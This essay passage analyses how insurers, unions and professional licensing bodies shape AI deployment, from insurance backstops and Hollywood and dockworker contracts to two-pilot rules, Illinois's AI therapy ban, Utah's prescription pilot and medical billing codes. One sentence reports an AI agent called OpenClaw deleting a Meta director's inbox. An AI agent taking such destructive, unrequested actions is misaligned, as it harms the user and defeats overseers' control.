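AIUC's clearest requests to government concern losses too big for insurers to bear. Its July 2026 report, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, written with researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and other organisations, says insurers could offer billions in AI cover by 2030 if the industry builds shared incident data, standards and monitoring. For catastrophes, it proposes special liability rules, a mutual insurer owned by the leading AI developers, and government backstops, under which the state pays losses above a set amount.

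The United States has created backstops before, for nuclear power in 1957 and for terrorism in 2002, after private insurers would not carry the whole risk. CSIS points out that the nuclear scheme covers roughly a hundred reactors at known sites under one regulator, while companies have built the same few AI models into millions of business processes.

A backstop is also a subsidy, the first item on Stigler's list of things an industry seeks from the state. It would let insurers collect premiums on the smaller losses and leave the largest to taxpayers. AI developers would also gain, because customers would have less reason to demand that developers pay for their own mistakes. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A government could charge developers for the protection, and charge more for risky systems, which would preserve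 some of their incentive to make systems safe.

Compulsory insurance would strengthen insurers more directly. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, a report published by the Institute for Law & AI, recommends it for certain AI uses. The report recommends strict liability for some kinds of AI harm, which means paying for the harm without proof of fault, and easier rules for technologies that are demonstrably safer, such as future self-driving cars. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led the *International AI Safety Report*, also favours compulsory liability insurance for AI companies.

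If insurance were mandatory, the amount required would determine which uses of AI could go ahead. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in 2025, and specialist insurers offer smaller companies $25 million to $50 million. A law requiring $1 billion of cover from every company that uses an AI agent to trade or to control machinery would effectively ban nearly all of them from doing so until insurers offered more, which would let insurers decide the order of deployment.

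### Does insurance make people safer?

Legal scholars disagree about how well insurers regulate. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that insurers can outperform government in some fields, because they collect better information about risk and can use prices and conditions to change behaviour. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz answered in 2022 that insurers usually do much less than this. An insurer can profit from a dangerous activity by pricing it correctly, without making it safer. If it funds prevention research, its rivals can copy the results, and a customer it has made safer may buy next year's policy elsewhere.

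Steam boilers are the best example for Ben-Shahar and Logue's argument. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured and could withdraw cover from unsafe ones. An inspector could see corrosion or a jammed safety valve, and the company would have to pay if the boiler exploded. But inspection reached only owners who bought a policy. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and two years later the state passed a boiler law.

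Insurers jointly fund car safety ratings through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which they founded in 1959, so no insurer has to pay alone for research that its rivals can copy. In 2012 IIHS introduced a harder test, in which a quarter of the car's front hits a barrier. Only three of the first 11 cars tested performed acceptably, and manufacturers redesigned their models. The pressure to redesign came mostly from buyers who read the ratings, and much less from insurance prices. A public rating of AI products could work the same way, even if no insurer covered them.

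Cyber insurance is the closest parallel to AI, and it supports the sceptics. According to CSIS, a 2025 study by Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow security questions and did not check the answers consistently. Insurers also arguably helped to finance attackers by reimbursing customers who had paid ransoms.

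CSIS accepts these findings but says they strengthen its case, because the cyber market lacked the shared data and means of checking that it wants for AI. That is hard to reconcile with its earlier claim, in the same paper, that cyber insurers determined what corporate security looked like in practice. Insurers had about 20 years and a strong financial reason to build those tools, but did not. This is a good argument for a public incident database, which both CSIS and the sceptics want, but a weak one for leaving the job to insurers.

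AI agents are harder to inspect than boilers because they keep sparse records and may behave differently when given the same task twice. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes how an agent called OpenClaw deleted the inbox of a director at Meta, and how hard it was to reconstruct what the agent had done and why. A certificate also covers only the system that was tested. If the developer changes the underlying model, or lets the agent make payments as well as answer questions, the old test results may no longer apply, just as a robotaxi's past miles are weaker evidence of its safety after an update.

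Because insurers control what they cover, they have a chance to do better with AI than they did with cyber insurance. They could require policyholders to log every action an AI agent takes, limit what it may spend, and retest it after each major change. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* argues for conditions like these over exclusions. The conditions would help only if insurers checked that policyholders met them, which cyber insurers failed to do.

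### What a slow transition is worth to insurers

An insurer gains from a change that it can measure as it happens, as in this example from car insurance. Suppose a million car owners each pay $1,500 a year, of which $975 covers claims and $525 covers the insurer's expenses and profit. If self-driving systems cut the cost of claims by 80 percent, to $195 a car, and the insurer keeps the same proportions, the premium falls to $300 and the total for expenses and profit falls from $525 million to $105 million.

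The insurer would lose much less if its prices were slow to reflect the cars' record. If it gave that record half the weight, it would estimate claims at $436 a car and charge $671. It would pay out $195, leaving $476 a car, or $476 million in total, nearly as much as before the change. Competition would reduce this margin, especially if a carmaker used its own data to offer cheaper insurance. The insurer therefore has a reason to delay recognising that the cars are safer, even if it doesn't want to keep them off the road.

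Insurers don't appear to have obstructed robotaxis. They paid for the IIHS crash study, and Swiss Re worked on the claims study that favoured Waymo. Unlike taxi drivers, insurers can also sell other products, and *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* forecasts growth in cover for AI agents and cyber attacks as car insurance declines.

Insurers may still find it hard to replace car premiums, because driverless cars move liability from millions of drivers to a few large companies. Unlike drivers, who have to buy insurance and have little bargaining power, a company with a big fleet can negotiate or set up a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its owner. Microsoft, Meta and Google already use captives for some cyber and platform risks, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered them.

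## Union contracts that limit automation

A union that can stop work may win a say over which machines an employer uses, because the employer needs its workers. The two sides write the result into a collective agreement, a contract that covers a whole workforce for a fixed number of years.

Clauses in a union contract can affect the order in which employers deploy AI. A notice clause requires the employer to tell the union about a new system and discuss it. A consent clause lets an individual worker refuse it. A pay clause requires the employer to pay even when the machine does the work, which reduces the savings. A staffing minimum requires a person to work alongside the machine, and a ban rules out a use until the contract ends. Employers tend to start with the uses that are cheapest and quickest to deploy under these clauses.

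A union contract binds only those who sign it. The US East and Gulf Coast dockworkers' contract covers ports from Maine to Texas but not Los Angeles, and the Hollywood agreements do not cover a start-up that makes films without union labour. Unions try to extend their protections by negotiating conditions on the sale of property. A shipping line that sells its chassis, the wheeled frames that carry containers, must make the buyer promise to keep using union members for repairs until September 2030. A studio that sells an actor's digital replica remains responsible for the union's protections unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the protections in writing.

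The current writers' agreement expires on 1 May 2030, the actors' on 30 June and the dockworkers' on 30 September, so all three groups will renegotiate their AI terms within a few months of each other.

### Writers and actors

Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023 (DLA Piper, 2023). Studios were already piling more work onto fewer writers when ChatGPT appeared, according to the union's magazine, *Written By*. The resulting agreement limits the use of AI but does not ban it, despite Showbiz411's headline "A.I. Banned." A studio may still give a writer an AI-generated draft, but it must disclose that AI generated it and cannot use it to reduce the writer's pay or credit. Writers may use AI if the company agrees, but the company cannot require them to. Studios therefore save little by having AI write a first draft, though they can still use it for tasks that no writer was paid to do.

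The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, signed its own agreement in November 2023. The agreement distinguishes a digital replica, a computer copy of a real performer, from a "synthetic", an AI-generated character that looks human but resembles no identifiable actor. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes the changes in the 2026 renewal.

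| Use | 2023 agreement | 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Altering a performance digitally | No new consent needed if the change stays within what the actor performed, recorded or had in the script | The same, but only a script the actor received by the last day of performing the scene counts |
| Dubbing a performance into another language with a replica | No consent needed | Consent needed for productions that start filming from July 2027 |
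| Using a replica that the producer did not make | Consent needed, pay open to negotiation | Consent, at least the day rate, and residuals (payments for reuse) where a live performance would earn them |
| Casting a synthetic in a human role | Notice to the union and bargaining | The same, and the synthetic must bring "significant additional value" |

Screen Daily reported that members approved the 2026 agreement with 91.4 percent in favour. The safeguard for dubbing comes several years after the technology became capable of it, because studios can use replicas without consent on anything they start filming before July 2027.

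The hardest bargaining in 2026 was over synthetics, or AI-generated performers. Observers expected SAG-AFTRA to ask that producers who used one pay the equivalent of an actor's wage into a fund, an idea called the "Tilly Tax" after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that the studios refused to consider it because their use of synthetics was still hypothetical. The studios have long resisted writing rules for technology with no record of use, and this resistance was also a cause of the 2023 deadlock.

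The two sides agreed on a test of "significant additional value" but did not define it. A producer must show that the synthetic adds value compared with both a live actor and a digital replica of one. If the union disagrees, it can go to arbitration and seek damages that may exceed an actor's pay. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, and he calls the uncertainty "itself a deterrent". Like the audit fee in the X-ray example, the delay is about the same for a one-day part as for a leading role, so it should deter synthetics most in small parts, where beginners find work.

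SAG-AFTRA got closer to what it wanted in advertising. It says that under the 2025 commercials contracts, using a replica to generate a performance costs 1.5 times the usual session fee, and other terms "remove economic advantages to the use of synthetic performers". An advertiser might still choose a replica to avoid travel or a reshoot, but would not save on the actor's fee.

The video-game agreement came after a strike that lasted almost a year. Members ratified it in July 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*. It requires disclosure and consent for replicas and lets performers suspend their consent to new material during a strike. The 2026 film agreement also bars producers from using a replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the actor could refuse the work. Without such a clause, a studio could keep filming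 with replicas of striking actors, and the union would lose the leverage it used to win the other clauses.

The WGA, the writers' union, won written notice and a discussion that can cover payment when studios license writers' work to train AI. The actors' union won a similar clause, but neither group won a right to payment. The actors' clause applies only when a studio sells a licence to an unaffiliated company for a publicly available system. A studio that trains a private model on its own films owes the actors' union no notice under that clause, which gives it a reason to build in-house first.

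### Dockworkers and cranes

Dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts won the outright ban that actors could not. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), had said it would accept neither automation nor semi-automation, according to The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6-Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology*. The union struck for three days in October 2024 and signed a six-year contract in March 2025 that raises top pay from $39 to $63 an hour.

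The *Master Contract* published by USMX, the port employers' association, bans fully automated terminals and equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction". The previous contract also had a ban, according to S&P Global (2023). The current ban does not cover a terminal where one person in a control room supervises 20 cranes, because that still involves human interaction. Most of the contract's limits on automation therefore come from other clauses.

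One contract provision prohibits remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, which lift containers on and off ships. Another covers new yard cranes, which stack containers on land. Operators may control these remotely, but each crane must have its own operator whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reported that the extra staffing also applied to existing cranes, but the contract keeps their current staffing.

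The staffing rule is expensive for employers. Labor Notes reports that the Port of Virginia plans 36 more semi-automated cranes. If ships and trucks overlapped for 16 hours a day, 300 days a year, one operator per crane would cost $9.3 million a year in basic wages at the top rate of $54 an hour that took effect in October 2026. If one person could supervise four cranes, wages would be $2.3 million. The rule would cost the port the difference, about $7 million a year, or more with overtime and benefits. Labor Notes also reports that these cranes need fewer workers than conventional ones, so the rule slows job losses but does not stop them.

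Any other new technology that affects jobs has to go through a fixed procedure before a terminal can buy it:

1. The employer writes to the union, describing the effects on safety, productivity, efficiency, capacity and staffing.
2. Local negotiators have 120 days to agree, during which the employer may demonstrate the technology for about 30 days.
3. If they fail, a committee of three union and three employer members has 30 days to settle the open issues.
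4. If the committee fails, the issues go to arbitration within 30 days, and the arbitrator must rule within 30 days of the end of the case.

This process can take up to 210 days, plus the hearings. The ruling is final, so the union can delay a technology by seven months or more but cannot veto one that the contract does not ban. Each agreement covers only one port or terminal, so the delay recurs at each one. The union can later demand an independent audit of whether the technology performs as the employer promised. A terminal that has broken the rules pays $10,000 a day, and if it refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labour.

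Port operators object that American ports are falling behind more automated ones such as Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore (Fortune, 2025). The union responds that automation eliminates jobs, and at a 2023 meeting its president, Harold Daggett, showed a video with the claim that about 600 dockworkers had lost their jobs to it at Los Angeles and Long Beach.

Studies give the employers' case mixed support. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, concluded in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. At Los Angeles and Long Beach, a study commissioned by employers found that paid hours had grown faster at the automated terminals than at the others, while one funded by the west coast dockworkers' union found that automation had eliminated 572 full-time jobs a year. Both could be right, because a terminal that attracts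 more cargo can add hours while using fewer people per container. There is less evidence on injuries. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2024 that the effects of automation varied at American ports.

The contract offers little evidence that the operators are there for safety. According to an appendix, people aided by cameras and anti-sway controls can stack containers two inches apart with precision comparable to automation. Comparable precision does not show that a crane without an operator would be dangerous. Elsewhere the contract sets exact safety standards. For example, a chassis counts as having major damage once its brake linings wear down to a quarter of an inch. The automation article contains no accident rate or similar threshold that a crane could meet to run with fewer people.

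### Paying for the machine

The same ports have an older way of sharing the gains from new technology. When shipping containers arrived in the 1950s, workers elsewhere could pack them, and dockworkers lost the work of loading loose cargo. In 1960 an arbitration board ordered employers to pay into a fund for each ton of cargo in containers that other workers had packed or unpacked. The rate rose with the degree of automation, from 35 cents a ton on conventional ships to $1 on ships largely converted for containers. Either side could ask to change the rates after October 1961 if containers affected jobs more or less than expected.

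Employers still pay these container royalties, which supplement dockworkers' wages and fund their health care. Containers spread despite the royalties, so such payments need not stop a technology, but they can drive trade away if they are too high. From 2015, the parties cut the combined charge on Caribbean cargo at certain ports from $5.10 a ton to 55 cents, because the full rate made it hard for shipping lines using union labour to compete.

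The Tilly Tax would have applied much the same idea to film, as Washington's proposed mileage charge would have done for robotaxis.

### One pilot in the cockpit

The dispute over airline crews is about regulation, which binds every airline and has no expiry date. European rules require two pilots at the controls of every jet airliner. Manufacturers want to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, an arrangement called extended minimum-crew operations. The aim is to reduce the number of pilots on long flights, which often carry a third or fourth so that the crew can take turns resting. A later step would be a single pilot for the whole flight.

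Pilots' unions oppose both through a campaign called Safety Starts with 2. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined in December 2026, and its *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* calls the proposal "cost-cutting dressed up as progress". The unions argue that two pilots check each other's work, share the load in an emergency and can take over from each other. The European Cockpit Association, which represents European pilots, also warns that putting economic gains first has tended to harm flight safety.

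*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes tests in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich, part of a study that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned from a consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. Nine crews each flew two scenarios, one with a passenger who became ill and the other with a double hydraulic failure. Each began with the captain leaving the cockpit, and the co-pilot then flew alone until deciding to call the captain back. The captain returned about two minutes after the call but was not supposed to help until 15 minutes after it, to allow for grogginess.

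Three of the nine lone pilots rated their mental workload in the hydraulic failure between 8 and 10 out of 10. One switched off the autopilot by accident and noticed only because an alarm sounded. Another, in the medical scenario, chose to divert to a closed airport and realised it was closed only while briefing the returning captain. Five captains broke the waiting rule in the medical scenario and six did in the hydraulic one. But every lone pilot handled the hydraulic checklist correctly, and one rated his workload close to zero throughout.

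These tests were too small to estimate how often things go wrong. No run had two pilots throughout, so a full crew might have made some of the same mistakes. The captains had not actually slept, and the workload ratings came from pilots, whose profession the change threatens. But the accidental autopilot disconnection and the wrong airport don't depend on anyone's opinion.

The overall assessment is in Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*. It identifies several gaps:

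- A colleague notices that a pilot has become incapacitated after about 90 seconds on average, according to one simulation study. Existing sensors are less reliable, especially when the pilot is only partly impaired.
- Nobody has found a technical or procedural substitute for all the checks that a second pilot makes.
- Grogginess can last up to 35 minutes after waking. A separate simulator test found no effect on crew performance, but it had few participants.
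- The period alone could last 150 minutes, while healthy pilots go to the toilet a little more than every two hours on average.

The researchers concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They did not find that the arrangement is dangerous. Manufacturers had not given them details of the systems meant to support a lone pilot, so they could not judge how well those systems work. EASA says the conclusion is based on current cockpit design. It now plans to develop monitoring and workload aids and gather data on them in ordinary two-pilot flights before considering smaller crews.

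For now, the unions and the study both support keeping two pilots at the controls. FLYER reported that the European Cockpit Association saw the idea of reducing crews as stalled. The unions and EASA disagree about what should happen if the technology improves. EASA could change its position as the evidence changes, whereas the transport federation's 2024 resolution opposes any future cut in crews. ITF's *Safety Starts With 2* calls reduced crews "the leading edge of automation-driven de-staffing across aviation".

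Current crews are also less alert than the campaign suggests. Daleo (2026), in *Survey*, reports that more than three-quarters of some 7,200 pilots questioned by the European Cockpit Association had experienced microsleeps on duty. Microsleeps make flying with a lone pilot riskier, since nobody else would be awake to notice, but they also make the second pilot an imperfect safeguard. Current rules already let one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes while the other flies. The study could not determine whether longer rests would leave crews less tired.

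Rutten and colleagues conclude in their final report that, if limits on pilots' working hours stay as they are, letting one pilot fly while the other rests would bring little economic benefit. If regulators lengthened those limits, a long flight that needs three pilots might need only two. Pilots in the Munich tests feared that such a flight would then depend on the rest periods, because waking a colleague could make the crew run out of legal working time before reaching the destination. A lone pilot might therefore hesitate to ask for help. Regulators could remove that pressure by keeping the existing limits.

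### Clauses about safety, income and consent

| Clause or demand | What it mainly protects | How open its supporters are | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent for digital replicas | An actor's control over their face and voice | Open | The actor's agreement |
| Extra pay for replicas in commercials | Income | Open | A new contract |
| No replicas during a strike | The union's bargaining power | Open | A new contract |
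| One operator per new yard crane | Jobs | Mostly open; the article's title includes "workforce protection" | A new contract |
| Two pilots at the controls | Safety, and also jobs | Lead with safety but also mention staffing | For EASA, evidence of equal safety; for the unions, nothing so far |

In Hollywood, producers are more likely than the union to raise physical safety. They justify synthetic performers partly by citing scenes too dangerous for a stunt performer. Crabtree-Ireland says the union would then ask why a digital replica of a member could not do the scene, since the member would be equally safe and would still be paid. That question is a good test of whether danger is the producer's real reason, and ports could use a similar one. If a terminal wants to remove a crane operator to prevent injuries, moving the operator to a control room might also prevent them, and the difference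 in cost would show how much of the terminal's case is about wages.

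## Professional bodies: licences and payment codes

A company whose AI treats patients or gives legal advice faces state laws that reserve those tasks for licensed people. These laws have no expiry date, unlike a dockworkers' contract that stops a port from running cranes without operators. Professional bodies lobby for such laws, and their members often sit on the boards that enforce them. American doctors also influence payment through the American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest doctors' organisation, which owns the list of codes that clinics use to bill insurers. A clinic that buys a tool without a code usually has to pay for it out of its own income.

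### Whether licences raise quality

A licensing exam tests practitioners rather than the work they go on to do. A dentist passes it once and may then practise for decades, unless the board takes the licence away. Economists have therefore asked whether stricter licensing leads to better results.

Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle compared the teeth of new US Air Force recruits from different states. Recruits from states with tougher licensing rules for dentists did not have healthier teeth, though dentists there charged more. Chiara Farronato and co-authors studied an online marketplace for home services and found that customers cared much more about ratings and prices than about whether a worker had a licence. Where licensing rules were stricter, there was less competition and prices were higher, but customers were no more satisfied.

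Customers can judge a paint job better than a medical decision, so these results may not carry over to riskier work. In the early twentieth century, American states began requiring midwives to have licences at different times. Mark Anderson and co-authors used these differences to estimate that licensing cut maternal deaths by about 7 percent. Many midwives had no formal training, and a woman in labour had little way of finding out. Licensing probably helps most in cases like this, where unqualified people do serious harm and customers cannot identify them.

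An AI system can't get a professional licence by passing an exam, as a person can, so a state has to suspend its licensing rule before it can find out how well the AI does the work. Utah has done this for legal advice and prescriptions, while Illinois has barred AI systems from providing therapy.

### Therapy in Illinois

Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in August 2025. Licensed therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing, record-keeping and analysing anonymised clinical data, according to the law firm Baker Botts. But nobody may use it to make therapeutic decisions, so the Act requires a human presence in therapy.

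The state openly had two aims. The stated purpose of the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* is to protect consumers from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI. Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025) quotes a second aim, "protecting the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers". The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, which represents some of those providers, publicly supported the Act. In Open Minds' *Illinois Enacts Law Prohibiting AI Therapy*, Mario Treto, the head of the state's licensing department, argued that computer programs "generate responses that harm patients".

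The Act's statement of purpose gives no count of such patients, though there were real failures to cite. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association took down its chatbot after users reported that it had given them dieting advice. But in 2025 researchers at Dartmouth College published a trial of a therapy chatbot with 210 adults. After four weeks, users with depression reported symptoms about half as severe as before, a much larger improvement than among people on a waiting list, who received no treatment. The trial does not show that the chatbot matches a therapist, because it had no comparison group in therapy and the researchers watched the conversations and could step in. It does suggest that a supervised product can help people who would otherwise go untreated.

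A company could not use such a trial to win permission in Illinois, because the Act contains no test for an AI product to pass. The Act applies to services offered as therapy, so it probably does not cover a general chatbot that someone in distress talks to. It therefore first stops the companies willing to call their product a treatment, which are also the most likely to test it as one. A regulator concerned only with safety would probably restrict the general chatbots first.

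### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax state rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. Under its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the start-up Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs that treat chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that a human doctor must write the first prescription, that the system refers doubtful requests to a doctor, and that it excludes painkillers, injectables and ADHD drugs. State officials hoped to cut costs and stop patients running out of medicine, especially in rural areas with few doctors.

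Doctors' organisations objected from the start. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without a physician's oversight put patients at risk. Utah's Medical Licensing Board then asked the state to suspend the pilot. In June 2026 the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, wrote to the board. It urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight, but did not ask for the pilot to be cancelled.

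When the board made its request, the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a licensed practitioner approves every renewal. According to News From The States, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential weaknesses. The lack of incidents is weak evidence of the AI's safety because a person was checking each decision, and the testers' findings matter more for the later phases.

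Alan Smith, who chairs the board, raised the most specific medical objection. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the list of drugs included blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. He often finds that a patient's condition has changed after six months. This is a real hazard, but the state could deal with it by taking blood thinners off the list or requiring a recent check-up for them. The hazard doesn't explain why a patient on a stable dose of blood pressure medicine needs a doctor's approval. Doctors also have income at stake, because a renewal can prompt an appointment.

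Doctors were to review the first 250 cases, after which the AI would decide without direct oversight, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). This safeguard is weaker than it looks, because even if the 250 reviews turned up no dangerous renewals, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand would take about 3,000 reviews without a dangerous renewal. Utah could get that evidence by extending the first phase, or by having doctors check a sample of renewals afterwards.

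Too much caution also has drawbacks. Zach Boyd, the head of Utah's AI office, told the Inquirer that Doctronic often passed uncontroversial decisions to doctors, which removes much of the saving. To judge the pilot against ordinary care, the state also needs to know how often clinics make mistakes when they renew prescriptions, and how often patients come to harm because they run out of pills while waiting for an appointment. Neither the AMA's statements nor the board's objections include either rate. The 12-month pilot began in January 2026, according to the Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot*, so Utah will soon have to decide whether to extend it.

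### Legal advice without a lawyer

Every American state restricts who may practise law, and most bar non-lawyers from owning law firms. In 2020 the Utah Supreme Court relaxed both rules for companies testing services in a supervised trial called a "sandbox". The court acted because many people cannot afford legal help, according to IAALS, a research institute at the University of Denver that is evaluating the programme.

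The Utah Office of Legal Services Innovation's *Sandbox Complaint Form* lists three harms that the office tracks: getting a wrong legal result, failing to use a legal right because of ignorance or bad advice, and buying an unnecessary service. This approach judges outcomes rather than the adviser's qualifications, so the same measure works for a lawyer, a trained assistant or an AI. The office's reports from the early years showed roughly one complaint about harm for every several thousand services. That rate probably understates the harm, because a tenant who never learns that she had a defence against eviction has no reason to complain. Utah could find some of these cases by having lawyers review a random sample of files, and it would need to review lawyers' own files for comparison.

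In 2022, by contrast, California's legislature barred the State Bar, which regulates lawyers, from spending money on a similar sandbox that would loosen the rules. Lawyers' groups and the heads of the legislature's judiciary committees had objected that the sandbox would let companies practise law for profit. Like the robotaxi plans in New York and Massachusetts, the proposal ended before it could produce any evidence.

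The company DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", planned in 2023 to feed arguments to a defendant in traffic court through an earpiece. Its founder dropped the plan, saying that state bar officials had threatened him with prosecution. A year later the Federal Trade Commission alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its service was as good as a human lawyer's, and the company paid $193,000 to settle. The bar officials were right to be suspicious of the product. But the commission used an ordinary rule against unsupported advertising, which does not stop a rival that has tested its service.

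### How a medical tool gets a price

A clinic that may lawfully use an AI tool still has to be able to afford it. Medicare, the federal health insurance for older and some disabled Americans, pays doctors by the service, and private insurers use the same list of codes, the AMA's Current Procedural Terminology (CPT). A new service usually goes through four steps:

1. The maker or a medical society applies to the AMA's CPT Editorial Panel, most of whose members are doctors. Advisers from the specialist societies comment, including societies whose members already do the work.
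2. The panel refuses, grants a temporary code for an emerging technology, or grants a permanent one. For a permanent code it expects any necessary federal clearance, widespread use by doctors and published evidence.
3. A second AMA committee, on which the main specialities have seats, surveys doctors about the time and effort involved. It then recommends a value to Medicare in relative value units.
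4. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, accepts or changes that value and multiplies it by a dollar rate that it sets each year.

In 2019, for example, a retinal photograph was worth 1.43 units, or about $52.

This process is awkward for AI. The units cover the doctor's work, the running costs of the practice and malpractice insurance. When software replaces the doctor's judgement, there is no doctor's work to count, so the largest part of many fees drops to zero. The usual method of calculating running costs adds up staff minutes and equipment time, with no obvious place for a software company's charge per patient. The panel also expects widespread use before it grants a permanent code, but few clinics will use a tool that nobody pays for.

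When changes to the fee schedule would raise spending by more than $20 million a year, CMS has to make offsetting cuts elsewhere, so money for a new service can also come out of doctors' fees for existing ones. A surgeon on the AMA's committee therefore has a financial reason to question a generous value for a radiologist's new software. Such questioning can protect Medicare from overpaying, but the surgeon's incentive doesn't depend on whether the software helps patients.

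### The eye test that got its own code

Diabetes can damage the retina without early symptoms, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations, which many of them miss. In 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that analyses retinal photographs taken in an ordinary clinic and identifies patients who have more than mild disease and should see an eye specialist. No doctor has to read the photographs. In the trial behind the decision, which the makers ran with 900 people at ten primary care sites, the software detected 87 percent of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91 percent of the others.

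At first the tool had no payment code of its own. The American Academy of Ophthalmology's *CPT code for New Technology IDx-DR* (2019) told eye doctors to bill for an ordinary retinal photograph and leave out the fee for interpreting it, since the device did the interpreting. The AMA's panel then created code 92229 for tests in which software analyses the image and reports on the spot. AAPC, which trains medical coders, says the neighbouring codes cover photographs that trained staff or a physician review remotely.

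In 2021, the code's first year, Medicare let the regional contractors that process its claims set the price instead of setting a national one, and their prices differed by a factor of nearly two. The table shows why this mattered, using an invented clinic that pays $25 a test for software and $5 a test for staff time. Its $15,000 camera lasts five years, which adds $6 a test at 500 tests a year, for a total of $36.

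| Payer | Payment per test | Clinic's gain or loss per test | Gain or loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare contractor in Kentucky, 2021 | $28.42 | −$7.58 | −$3,790 |
| Medicare contractor in Ohio, 2021 | $29.45 | −$6.55 | −$3,275 |
| Three other Medicare contractors, 2021 | $54.51 | +$18.51 | +$9,255 |
| Medicare nationally, 2022 | about $45 | about +$9 | about +$4,500 |
| Alabama Medicaid, from October 2023 | $28.08 | −$7.92 | −$3,960 |

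A clinic that would buy the tool in Florida would refuse it in Kentucky, even though Kentucky had the fifth-highest rate of diabetes among American adults, according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology. For 2022, CMS accepted that its usual method missed the main cost of the service, the software, and set a national price by borrowing the value of another eye-care code. This came four years after the FDA authorised the tool. Medicaid, the insurance programme for people with low incomes, can still pay less, as Alabama Medicaid's *New Coverage for procedure code 92229* (2025) shows.

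The ophthalmologists' academy complained that the contractors' prices were too low, which is unusual for a professional body when a machine can do its members' work. It probably did so because the software mostly helps its members. Family doctors' clinics use the software on patients who were not seeing an eye specialist and refer those with disease to one. A profession has much less reason to oppose a tool that brings it patients than one that does its best-paid work.

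The test remained uncommon even after it had a set price. Kevin Wu and colleagues at Stanford searched a large database of American insurance claims from 2018 to mid-2023 and found only about 15,000 for AI diagnosis of diabetic eye disease, though it was still one of the two most-used AI services they found. Clinics could also bill for retinal photographs under other codes. Before code 92229 was introduced, many billed for an ordinary photograph when a specialist reviewed it remotely, because the proper codes paid as little as $16, according to Retinal Physician.

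How much Medicare pays for newer AI tools depends heavily on how the price is set. The 2026 edition of the payment codes added a permanent code for software that measures fatty deposits in the heart's arteries from a scan. Medicare pays hospitals about $950 for that analysis, roughly 20 times what it pays for the eye test, though both use software to read an image. Hospitals bill under a separate Medicare system, which can place a new service in a price band based on its reported cost.

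### Sedasys and the anaesthesiologists

In 2000, Johnson & Johnson began developing Sedasys, a machine that sedated patients during colonoscopies and similar examinations of the stomach. It gave propofol, a fast-acting drug that, under its label, only people trained in general anaesthesia may give. The machine tracked breathing, oxygen, heart rate and blood pressure, and regularly prompted the patient to squeeze a handset. If oxygen fell or breathing slowed, it reduced or stopped the drug and raised the oxygen supply. A gastroenterologist and a nurse could run it without an anaesthesiologist.

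Anaesthesiologists had a lot of income to lose, since Americans spent an estimated $1.1 billion on anaesthesia services for colonoscopies in 2009, according to Americus Times-Recorder's *Sedation device could replace doctors* (2015). They lobbied against the Sedasys sedation machine for years, arguing that it could not match their skills or handle an emergency. An FDA advisory panel nevertheless recommended approval by 8 votes to 2 in May 2009, according to Pink Sheet's *J&J Appeals FDA "Not-Approvable" Letter For Sedasys Sedation System*. The FDA rejected it in 2010, the same year Europe and Canada approved it. The American Society of Anesthesiologists backed the rejection, citing a lack of safety data and limits in how the device measured oxygen and breathing.

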